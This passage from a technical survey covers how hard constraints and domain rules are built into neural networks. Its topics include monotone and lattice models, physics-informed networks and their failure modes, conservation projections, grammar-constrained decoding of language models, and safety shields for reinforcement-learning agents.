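Other shape rules relate an output to an input. For example, a model's predicted risk should perhaps never fall as blood pressure rises, if everything else about the patient stays the same. *Improving Deep Learning Models via Constraint-Based Domain Knowledge* (Borghesi, Baldo and Milano, 2020) gives monotonicity as an example of a constraint that involves both inputs and outputs. A layer that receives only one output at a time cannot enforce monotonicity.

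A monotone network enforces monotonicity by restricting its weights. If no weight on any path from blood pressure to the output is negative, and no unit's activation function ever decreases, then raising blood pressure cannot lower the value of any unit on those paths, including the output. Training can keep these weights positive by storing each one as eʷ, which is positive for every w. Other inputs can first pass through an unrestricted part of the network.

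Requiring non-negative weights can exclude relationships the developer meant to allow. Many networks use max(0, z) in their units. With non-negative weights, the output of such a network can only bend upwards, so it can represent a risk that rises ever faster but not one that rises and then levels off. Units with an S-shaped function remove this limit.

A *lattice* is a table of values with interpolation between its entries. Suppose the table gives non-smokers a risk of 2% at low blood pressure and 5% at high blood pressure, and smokers 4% and 9%. A non-smoker with blood pressure halfway between the two gets 3.5%. The risk rises with blood pressure everywhere because 5% is more than 2% and 9% is more than 4%. Training only has to preserve these two inequalities, and anyone can check them by reading the table.

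A finer table can follow any rising function more closely, but tables grow quickly with the number of inputs. With just two values for each of the 18 features in the diabetes study, a table would need 2¹⁸ = 262,144 entries. Lattice networks therefore combine many small tables that each cover a few inputs. The network is still monotone if the combining step is monotone, but it may poorly represent interactions between inputs that share no table.

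### Symmetry

A symmetry is a change to the input that should leave the output the same, or change it in a known way. Swapping two sentences, for example, should not change whether they contradict each other. If a network gives the pair a score of 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the system can output the average, 0.5, for both. This guarantees the same score in either order but requires running the network twice.

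Convolutional layers, widely used in networks for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position, so if a shape moves ten pixels to the right, the layer's response moves with it. The design also assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which Borghesi and colleagues count as implicit domain knowledge. For a set of objects in no particular order, a network can process each object with the same weights and add the results, since a sum doesn't depend on the order.

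These networks cannot distinguish between inputs that the symmetry makes equivalent. If a digit reader gives the same output for every rotation of an image, it cannot tell a 6 from a 9. If a network only adds up the words of a sentence, it gives the same output for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". More training data cannot help in either case. The symmetry can also be imperfect. Convolution treats pixels at the edge of an image differently, and many networks shrink the image between layers, so moving an object by one pixel can still change the output.

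### Physics-informed networks

A differential equation describes how a quantity changes over space or time. *Physics-informed neural networks*, or PINNs, add such an equation to the training loss. According to *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022), Dissanayake and Phan-Thien pioneered the approach in work published in 1994, and Raissi and colleagues later coined the name.

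The network takes a position x and a time t and outputs û(x, t), an estimate of the quantity at that position and time, so one trained network usually represents the solution of one problem. The software that computes gradients for training can also compute how û changes with x and t.

A simple example is the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

which describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. Suppose the pattern starts as the wave sin x on a loop of length 2π, so that whatever leaves at one end re-enters at the other. The exact solution is sin(x − βt). The loss is

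(1/N₀) Σ (û(xᵢ, 0) − sin xᵢ)² + (λ/N₁) Σ (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + (1/N₂) Σ (û(0, tᵢ) − û(2π, tᵢ))²

The first term, the data term, compares the network's output with the known starting wave at points where t = 0, and developers can add any later measurements to it. Training evaluates the second, the equation term, at random positions and times throughout the domain, which requires no known solution at those points. The third, the boundary term, compares the network's output at the two ends of the loop at the same times. The weight λ needs tuning, as it does for logical rules.

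A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the equation and the boundary condition perfectly. Only the data term counts against it.

### Why training fails on simple equations

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained PINNs on this problem in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. They used four layers of 50 units, tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2 and averaged the results over at least ten runs. The networks found good solutions only for small values of β.

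They also tested a reaction–diffusion equation, ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x² + ρu(1 − u), which describes a substance that spreads at a rate set by ν and grows at a rate set by ρ. The table gives the error relative to the size of the true solution. The last two rows use ρ = 5.

| Problem | Ordinary PINN | With a changed training procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| Convection, β = 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
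| Convection, β = 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 2 | 50.7% | 1.2% |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 6 | 96.0% | 1.7% |

By this measure, a network that outputs zero everywhere has an error of 100%, so an error of 96% is barely better than predicting zero. Yet the convection equation has a simple exact solution, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues solved the reaction–diffusion equation with a standard method that alternates short steps of reaction and diffusion.

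For the convection rows, Krishnapriyan and colleagues used a curriculum, first training the network on a slow wave, then using its weights as the starting point for a faster one, and so on up to the target speed. For reaction–diffusion, they divided the time into short segments and used the solution at the end of each segment as the starting condition for the next. Neither change altered the network, so it was already large enough. The researchers blame the equation term for making the loss so irregular that training gets stuck. Lowering λ made the loss smoother but led to solutions that did not obey the equation.

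*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues instead that failed networks are in the same valley of the loss as the true solution, but that training stops before they reach it. Its remedy is 64-bit arithmetic. The more common 32-bit numbers carry only about seven significant digits, so rounding can hide small improvements in the loss and trigger the stopping rule too early. If this is right, some reported failures come from the arithmetic rather than from the penalty.

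*Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) enforces constraints through constrained optimisation instead of a fixed penalty, and reports improvements of several orders of magnitude on its test problems.

Developers can also build the starting and boundary conditions into the output. For the convection problem, they can define

û(x, t) = sin x + t × N(sin x, cos x, t)

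where N is the network. At t = 0 the second part vanishes and leaves the correct wave, and the two ends of the loop always agree because N sees x only through its sine and cosine. Only the equation term is left to train. In *A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints* (2026), penalties on the boundary conditions led to clearly larger errors than built-in conditions under the same training settings. The paper cautions that these runs do not show the best that penalties can achieve.

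No PINN variant is best for every equation. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, reanalysed the PINNacle benchmark and found that eight of eleven variants each performed best on at least one of 18 tasks.

### Enforcing conservation laws exactly

Some physical requirements are simpler than the full equation. For example, the total amount of dye in a sealed tank stays constant. The network's values at a grid of points give an approximate total, and a projection can shift those values to the nearest set with the correct total.

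*Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Baez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for a projection that adjusts a network's output to match a known total or sum of squares. To correct a total, the projection adds the same amount everywhere. If four equal cells contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and the true total is 12, each cell gains 0.5. To correct a sum of squares, which represents energy in some systems, the projection multiplies every value by the same factor.

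They compared three networks on five equations, with ten runs each: a plain PINN, a PINN with an added penalty on the total, and a PINN with the projection. The networks also received 100 points from the true solution, or 1,000 for the two-dimensional problem. The table gives the relative error of the solution, followed by the absolute error in the total.

| Equation | Plain | Penalty | Projection |
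|---|---|---|---|
| Advection, 1D | 16.2%; 0.13 | 1.05%; 0.003 | 0.83%; 0.000007 |
| Advection, 2D | 1.58%; 1.17 | 16.8%; 0.004 | 8.03%; 0.000005 |
| Wave | 3.27%; 2.10 | 1.97%; 0.40 | 1.95%; 0.00001 |
| Korteweg–De Vries | 8.66%; 4.04 | 15.4%; 1.57 | 8.18%; 0.00001 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.195%; 0.13 | 0.209%; 0.05 | 0.121%; 0.00001 |

Advection is another name for convection, and the Korteweg–De Vries equation describes waves in shallow water. Errors in the total were about 400 to 140,000 times smaller with the projection than with the penalty. Accuracy improved much less, except on 1D advection, where the penalty had already achieved most of the improvement.

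The 2D advection row may contain a misprint. In the printed results, the projection made the error five times larger. But according to the paper's text, the plain network was the most accurate in only one of 15 comparisons, while in the printed results it is the most accurate in five, three of them for this equation. If the plain network's error were actually 15.8%, most of this disagreement would disappear, and the projection would have halved the error. The projection also raised the training time on this problem from 9 seconds to 314.

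A network can obey a conservation law exactly and still be inaccurate, because many wrong solutions have the same total as the right one. In the convection example, the total of sin x over the loop is zero at every moment, so a network that outputs zero everywhere conserves it. Requiring the network to conserve the sum of squares as well rules out that answer but still allows a wave that never moves, which can be off by 200%.

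The guarantee covers the sum over the grid points, because the integral of a network's output generally can't be computed exactly. Correcting the total can also break another law. If four cells contain 0, 0, 4 and 8 units of dye and the true total is 10, subtracting 0.5 from each cell leaves two of them with a negative amount.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators*, let the network learn where to put the correction. Each cell receives a share of the missing amount, and the shares add up to 1, so the total is still exact. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a shortfall of 2 units adds 1.4 to the first cell and 0.2 to each of the others. They report that this method was consistently more accurate than common ways of enforcing conservation. They also found that when a penalty was used instead, even a small change in the penalty's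 weight could seriously harm the results.

A network can also obey a law by construction. When a fluid of constant density flows in two dimensions, as much flows into every small region as flows out, so the two velocity components satisfy ∂v₁/∂x + ∂v₂/∂y = 0. If a network outputs a single smooth function ψ, and the program sets v₁ = ∂ψ/∂y and v₂ = −∂ψ/∂x, the two terms cancel at every point, without a grid. However, the network cannot represent a flow with a source or a drain.

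Hamiltonian networks similarly output an energy and derive the motion from it in a way that keeps the energy constant. They conserve the energy they have learned, which may differ from the true energy, and in their basic form they cannot represent friction.

*Enforcing governing equation constraints in neural PDE solvers via training-free projections* (2025) projects a network's finished outputs onto the full governing equation, and reports far fewer violations and better accuracy than physics-informed training. But an equation with given starting and boundary values usually has only one solution, so projecting exactly onto the equation and those values amounts to solving the equation, with the network's output as a first guess.

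### Comparisons with ordinary solvers

If the equation is fully known, conventional numerical programs can already solve it, and users can usually reduce the error by refining the grid. A network is useful for this only if it is faster at the same accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined how well researchers had tested this. Their search found 82 articles available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method, four that it did worse, and two that the results were similar or mixed.

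A fair comparison had to test the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and it had to use an efficient standard method. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win for machine learning, 60 (79%) failed at least one of these conditions, two possibly did, and 14 met both. McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger standard methods to repeat the comparisons from ten articles. In seven, the standard method outperformed machine learning. In the most cited article, the speedup fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold.

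McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of the main count because standard methods were already known to be faster at solving a fully specified equation. They separately drew a random sample of 60 articles that applied PINNs to fluid equations, and only seven of these reported anywhere how the speed compared with standard solvers. Of the 76 articles in the main count that claimed to beat standard solvers, 61 reported the comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim see this as evidence that researchers tend to leave out unfavourable results, though they accept that it isn't proof.

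McGreivy and Hakim's review covers only fluid equations, in problems where the equation is complete. Most of the networks it counts learned from solver data, so it measures claims about speed, not the value of adding physics. Brandstetter (2024), in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, accepts that fair comparisons have been a problem and asks for stronger benchmark problems. He co-wrote one of the ten articles that McGreivy and Hakim repeated.

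Later comparisons are more favourable to networks, within limits. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared neural operators with well-matched standard solvers on groundwater flow, a turbulent fluid and the air pressure on cars. Neural operators learn to map the description of a problem to its solution, so they can handle many related problems. They could be much faster at low to moderate accuracy in all three tests, but could not compete at high accuracy. On groundwater flow, increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 8,000 reduced the error only from 0.92% to 0.49%.

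Huang and Stuart deliberately left out the computing time for training and for generating the data. Huang and colleagues included it for a similar groundwater problem and found that, for errors below 1%, a network saves time only after more than 30,000 uses. They also calculated that, in an application from the article that introduced one popular neural operator, a 440-fold speedup per use becomes about 1.5-fold overall.

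The case for PINNs is stronger when part of the equation is unknown and a few measurements are available to estimate it. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge some success on these problems, but say that PINNs do not seem to outperform grid-based alternatives.

### When the law is only approximately true

A small error in an enforced law can cause a large error in the prediction. Suppose a wave moves at speed 31, but the developer enforces the convection equation with β = 30, which is about 3% too low. After one unit of time, the predicted wave lags by 1 radian, giving a relative error of 96%. Measurements cannot correct this if the equation is a hard constraint. With a penalty, training produces a compromise that depends on λ and may fit neither the data nor the equation. If the form of the law is right and only the speed is uncertain, the developer can let training adjust β along with the weights.

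Forcing a network to conserve a quantity gives wrong results if the system leaks. If a tank loses 10% of its dye every hour, 100 units become 59 after five hours, but projecting the network's output onto the original total would put the missing 41 units back. *Stochastic Dimension Implicit Functional Projections for Global Integral Conservation in High-Dimensional PINNs* (2026) therefore enforces a total only if the equation and boundary conditions keep it constant, or if its changes over time are already known. For their reaction–diffusion test, where the total grows, Baez and colleagues supplied the changing total by calculating it from the reference solution. Someone using the method on a new problem would need another source for that total.

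Shape rules can be false as well. Suppose the true risk of an illness is 3% for people of low body weight, 1% for medium and 2% for high. If the network must never predict a lower risk for a higher weight, and the groups are equally large, the fit with the smallest squared error is 2% for everyone. The rule removes the effect of weight, including the real increase from medium to high. The predictions obey the rule, so only a comparison with the recorded illnesses in each group would reveal the error.

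## Constraining text and actions produced step by step

The diabetes models output all ten risks together, so a layer can compare them before anyone acts on them. By contrast, a language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a robot carries out each move before it chooses the next. Each step can obey the rules and still lead to a point where every further step breaks them, so enforcement has to take later steps into account. For example, if a sentence must have exactly ten words and end with "in the park", its eighth word must be "in". Any other eighth word makes the rule impossible to satisfy, although nothing looks wrong until the end.

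### Masking tokens with a grammar

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the text so far, and a program draws one token according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn.

A *grammar* is a set of rules for building valid strings, such as the rule that every opening bracket needs a closing one. Developers often use one to make a model write JSON, a format of named fields that other programs can read. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual method. A parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens the grammar allows next. The program then *masks* all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to one, and draws the next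 token from them.

A full parser allows a token only if at least one valid ending remains after it. Simpler checkers reject only tokens that cause an immediate error, and can reach a point where every possible next token causes one. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the program then has to backtrack. Even a full parser cannot guarantee valid text if the program reaches a length limit before writing the last bracket.

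Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain both a closing quotation mark and the comma after it, which are separate symbols in JSON. A checker that accepts one symbol at a time forbids this token and forces the model to produce the same text with a less common sequence of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy and proposes DOMINO, a method that enforces a grammar while intervening as little as possible.

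### How masking changes the probabilities

Suppose a model starts a text with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. If it continues freely, a text that starts with A turns out valid with probability 0.01, and one that starts with B with probability 0.9. The probabilities of the valid texts are then

- starting with A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- starting with B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Only 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%, of the model's valid texts start with A. But a valid ending exists after either letter, so the parser allows both, and masking still picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask forces an ending to which the model gives a very low probability.

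The correct probabilities come from removing the invalid texts and rescaling the rest, as Semantic Probabilistic Layers do for combinations of labels. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes the goal as preserving ratios, so a valid text that is twice as probable as another under the model should still be twice as probable under the constraint. This requires multiplying each token's probability by the chance that an unconstrained continuation after it will be valid. That chance can't be computed efficiently for a language model, because every later token depends on all the earlier ones.

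Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the distortion with a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs ended in 1. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the grammar allows only more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an exact version of this example. A model that assigns equal probability to all binary strings should produce each of the 17 valid ones with probability 1/17, but with masking it produces 00000 half the time.

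The distortion is small when the model would nearly always produce valid text anyway. With chances of 0.98 and 0.99 instead of 0.01 and 0.9, the correct share for A is 89.9%, and masking gives 90%.

### Learning from repeated samples

The simplest correct method, *rejection sampling*, lets the model write without constraints and discards invalid texts. In the example, it needs about ten attempts per valid text, but if each token in a 500-token text had a 1% chance of breaking the grammar, it would need about 150.

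Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and learns from each sample. After producing 00000, it adds up the probability that the mask removed and calculates that, without the mask, a string starting with 0 would almost never have been valid. It then lowers its estimate of the chance that such a string will be valid, so the next sample will very probably start with 1. Park and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the correct values.

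ASAp can converge slowly, though. It was compared with masking on 36 problems, with 2,000 samples drawn for each problem from the model Mistral-7B. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, ASAp did so 69 times and masking 363 times, because masking happened to favour the most likely answer. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same problems. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls ASAp inefficient in practice because it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. The paper instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that randomly change one sample to propose the next, then accept or reject the change so that the samples approach the right distribution.

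Another remedy is to generate several texts with the mask and weight each one by the shares of probability that the mask left at each step, multiplied together. Out of 100 masked texts in the example, about 90 start with A and get a weight of 0.01 each, for a total of 0.9. The other ten start with B and get a weight of 0.9 each, for a total of 9. If one text is then drawn with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that it starts with A is 0.9 / 9.9, which is the correct 9%.

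*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) combines such weights with a faster way of applying the constraint. The program draws a token, checks it and draws again if the constraint forbids it, which requires far fewer checks than testing the entire vocabulary at each step. Stronger models propose forbidden tokens less often, so the method runs faster with them.

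### Ctrl-G: estimating the future with a simpler model

In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) use a second, simpler model to estimate the chance of a valid ending. Their system, Ctrl-G, has two parts besides the language model.

The first is a *finite automaton*, which reads a text token by token and moves between a fixed number of states. An automaton for "the text must contain 'gets cold'" needs three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. The text satisfies the rule if the automaton finishes in the third state. Developers can combine automata, for example to require three phrases and a maximum length.

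The second is a *hidden Markov model*, which approximates the language model. Like the automaton, it moves between states, but it does so at random, and the probability of each token depends only on the current state. A program can therefore easily work backwards from the last position and compute, for every pair of a hidden Markov model state and an automaton state, the probability that the automaton will end in an accepting state. At each step, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for a token by this estimate.

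The guarantee holds even if the estimate is inaccurate, because a token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy always gets zero. Inaccuracy affects only the quality of the text. If the simpler model estimated the chances in the example at 0.05 and 0.8, Ctrl-G would pick A 36% of the time, which is too often but much closer to 9% than to 90%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with sentences that must end in "in the park". A system that only masks wrote an unrelated fragment and attached the phrase to it, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

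In the main test, systems had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, sometimes with required phrases, a set length or both. Ctrl-G used a language model with 7 billion parameters and a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion, trained on 5 million texts that the language model generated. Human raters scored the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints. The last column counts texts that met the constraints and scored above 3.

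| System and task | Quality | Constraints met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, continuation | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Ctrl-G, continuation | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-4, insertion | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Ctrl-G, insertion | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. Each system produced 128 texts per example, and the researchers kept the most probable one. They could first have discarded every GPT-4 text that broke a constraint, since a short program can count words and look for phrases. In most cases, some of the 128 texts would probably have passed. GPT-4 is also an old model now. The results show that a small model can follow such rules exactly and still write well, but they don't show that larger models need this method.

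The time added per token grows in proportion to the size of the automaton, so Ctrl-G suits rules that a small automaton can express. It also needs a separate hidden Markov model for each language model, but not for each rule.

### Locally constrained resampling

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, start from a complete text. Their method, Gen-C, works as follows:

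1. The model writes a text freely, which may break the rule.
2. For each position, a program computes how probable every other token would be there if the rest of the text stayed the same.
3. It treats the positions as independent, so that a compiled circuit can remove all combinations that break the rule and draw a valid text near the original.
4. It repeats this to get several valid texts, weights them to correct for the approximation, and draws one.

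Every output satisfies the rule, but the probabilities are exact only in the limit of many samples.

In one test, a network chose routes across the 12×12 *Warcraft* maps one move at a time. Without constraints, 76.6% of its routes were valid and 62.0% were optimal. Gen-C raised these figures to 100% and 78.1%. Drawing many unconstrained routes and resampling among them reached 84.5% and 69.1%, so part of the gain came from taking more samples.

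On Sudoku, Llama3-8B with Gen-C solved every puzzle, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 26.2%. This is little evidence of the language model's own ability, because the puzzles had only ten empty cells and a proper Sudoku has only one solution that obeys the rules, so any method that enforces all the rules must find it.

The third test banned a list of offensive words. According to an automatic classifier, Llama3-8B produced at least one toxic continuation for 38.3% of prompts likely to draw toxic replies. Masking the words lowered this to 32.4%, and Gen-C lowered it to 28.0%. Gen-C probably did better because it can also change the words before a banned word, whereas masking removes the banned word after the model has begun an insult. But more than a quarter of the prompts still led to toxic text that contained no banned word.

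### Checking prefixes with a satisfiability solver

A network can also produce labels one at a time. In *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary network to score each label separately. A second network goes through the labels in order and decides each one from the scores and its earlier decisions. At each step, a procedure called beam search keeps the four most probable partial answers.

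To guarantee that the final answer follows the rules, a satisfiability solver checks whether each partial answer can still be completed without breaking them, and the program drops those that cannot. In the shark example, the program drops an answer that includes both "shark" and "mammal" before the network reaches "fish", because no value for "fish" would work. CCN+ and CASPER avoid such dead ends by compiling the rules in advance. The solver needs no compilation and accepts any propositional rule, but it must run again for every partial answer. For a data set of songs with 174 labels, it can run over a thousand times per song.

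In a comparison on 11 data sets with up to 344 rules, an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. On the Arts data set, the first network alone reached 20.9%, an earlier clamping layer called CCN reached 22.2%, and the sequential model reached 36.5%. The sequential model beat both on eight of the nine data sets where the results differed noticeably.

Adding the solver hardly changed the accuracy because the sequential model rarely broke the rules. On four data sets, the first network broke at least one rule in 10% to 20% of its answers, while the sequential model did so in almost none. The sequential model had learned the rules from the labels, because each decision took the earlier ones as input. The exception was the song data set, where the sequential model broke rules in 3.6% of its answers and the first network in none. The solver is still needed if even one violation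 matters.

Buleshnyi and colleagues also tried penalising invalid answers for unlabelled examples. An invalid answer may begin like the correct one, so they did not penalise any beginning that it shared with a valid answer in the same beam. The penalty was still unstable. It raised accuracy by about 5 points in the best case and lowered it by about 70 in the worst, when 90% of the training data had no labels. They caution that the rules in these data sets are often very simple, and that they compared few competing methods.

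### Whether format requirements lower the quality of answers

A rule about format should not affect whether an answer is right. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether it does, using ten language models, JSON and three other formats, and tasks in mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. It compared free-form answers with answers whose format was requested in the prompt, both with and without masking to enforce the format. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three tasks, and the average change in percentage points.

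| Model | Free-form | Requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
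| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six models with public weights, at the top of the table, most of the loss came from the request, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for masking under the same full prompt. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make more answers correct. Correcting the distortion masking causes can therefore recover only a small part of the loss in such tasks.

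Asking for a formatted answer seems to lower accuracy by shortening the model's visible reasoning. In 71% of the pairs Lee and colleagues compared, the formatted answer was shorter than the free one. Letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the answer improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Letting it reason in a hidden scratchpad first improved accuracy in 43 but lowered it in 11. Lee and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason to put the reasoning first, a 2025 proof by Debangshu Banerjee and others that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only a limited class of problems.

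Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy from the request. But GPT-5.4-nano did very badly when masking enforced formats other than JSON. On mathematics with XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it wrote correctly formatted responses with placeholders in the answer field, such as a promise to solve the problem.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that the loss depends on how close a task is to the limit of the model's ability. Anthropic's small Haiku model was 52.5% accurate with JSON, although a program could read every answer, and 80.7% accurate when a prose prompt asked for the same information. The larger Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% with either. On competition mathematics problems, even the still larger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. These results conflict with the Haiku result in the table unless the tasks or prompts explain the difference. It is unwise to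 assume a model is unaffected without testing it on the task at hand.

Constraints can help when they encode part of what makes an answer correct. Lee and colleagues cite 2025 work by Federico Raspanti and others in which masking improved the translation of text into logic by preventing malformed formulas. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints that match the target programming language help small models more than large ones.

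### Training language models to respect rules

Masking leaves the model unchanged, so it still assigns probability to texts that violate the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) also applies the mask during training. The model writes complete texts under the grammar, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that earn high rewards. If the forced endings after A are poor, training lowers the probability of A. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the original. The method does not restore the original probabilities among valid texts, but that may not matter for a task with a clear measure of success.

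*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G to produce training examples. Ctrl-G steers the model towards reasoning that satisfies a chosen constraint, and the model then learns from the results. The same hidden Markov model, built before training starts, works for all the constraints.

Other rules connect the answers to different questions. A model might answer "yes" to "Is an albatross a bird?" with probability 0.9 and to "Is an albatross an animal?" with probability 0.6. A grammar for a single answer can't prevent this inconsistency, but the semantic loss can penalize it. Training with the rule that every bird is an animal raises the probability of "animal", but it also lowers the probability of "bird", just as it lowered the "red light" score in the driving example. To prevent this, the training has to include known facts, such as "an albatross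 is a bird". Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari have trained language models with a loss of this kind, using a set of facts and rules.

A rule loss of this sort is still a soft constraint. The model's answers may satisfy the rule for one wording of a question and violate it for another, so a test should include wordings that did not appear in training.

### Checking answers against written policies

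Companies that use language models to answer questions about their own policies can check each answer before sending it. Experts or a language model first translate the policy into logical rules. For each conversation, a language model translates the facts and the answer into the variables used in those rules, and a solver compares them with the rules.

Suppose a policy gives parental leave to employees who have worked for at least 12 months, unless they are on a temporary contract. An employee writes that she has worked for exactly 12 months, and the model answers that she can take leave. The solver first looks for a case that fits the facts and the policy in which she cannot take leave, and finds one, because she might be on a temporary contract. It then looks for a case in which she can, and finds that too. The answer therefore neither follows from the policy nor contradicts it, so the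 system should ask about her contract. The answer would have been proved if the solver had found only a case in which she can take leave, and refuted if it had found only a case in which she cannot.

The solver's reasoning is exact, but it applies only to the formulas. If someone translates "at least 12 months" as "more than 12 months", the solver will always prove that an employee with exactly 12 months cannot take leave. This error is harder to notice than an ordinary wrong answer because it comes with a proof.

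Such errors are likely enough to matter. In tests by Bortolotti and colleagues, even the best language model mistranslated some carefully prepared descriptions, and real policies are longer and vaguer. If a translator handles each clause correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it will translate a 20-clause policy without error only 67% of the time.

People can review the translation of the policy once and test it on cases with known answers, especially boundary cases such as exactly 12 months. A solver can also search for cases where two independent translations differ, though this won't reveal a mistake that both share. The translation of each conversation is harder to control because it is done anew for every answer and nobody reviews it. If 1% of these translations are wrong, 100 of every 10,000 answers are checked against the wrong facts.

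### Shielding an agent's actions

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. This can be dangerous, because the agent receives a low reward for a crash only after it happens. A *shield* is a program that stops the agent from taking actions that could lead to a violation. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields computed from temporal logic for reinforcement learning in 2018.

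A shield needs a temporal rule and a model of how actions change the environment. For a robot that drives towards a wall, the rule is "always not crashed". At each step the robot can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. The model only has to include the speed and the number of free cells, not the rewards or anything else that doesn't affect the rule.

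Before the robot starts, a program computes the safe situations by working backwards. It first marks every situation in which all three actions cause an immediate crash. It then keeps marking situations in which every action leads to a crash or to a marked situation, until there are no more to mark. At speed 4, the first round marks situations with up to two free cells, because even a braking robot moves three. The second round adds those with three and four free cells, and the third adds those with five. With six free cells, the robot can still brake by moving 3, 2 and 1 cells. In general, a robot at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells.

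Suppose the robot starts at speed 4 with ten free cells ahead and chooses two actions. Of the nine possible pairs, one causes a crash within the two steps, and five others leave the robot too fast to stop in time. A check without look-ahead would reject only the pair that crashes, so it would approve eight pairs, though only three are safe. The shield forbids acceleration at the first step because it would leave the robot at speed 5 with five free cells, and stopping from that speed takes ten. If the robot keeps its speed, six cells remain, and the shield then allows only braking.

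The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, much as a mask does for tokens, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If it replaces an action during training, the learning program must record the action the robot actually took. Otherwise the agent will credit its unsafe choice with the good result. The correction rate is the share of steps on which the shield intervenes. If this rate is high at the end of training, the agent still depends on the shield.

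Shields have a harder task than parsers. A parser can accept a prefix if at least one valid ending exists, because the language model chooses every token of its answer. A robot doesn't control other vehicles, so its shield must find an action that is safe whatever they do. For rules that depend on the past, such as "after an alarm, stay still for three steps", the shield also tracks the state of an automaton like the ones in Ctrl-G.

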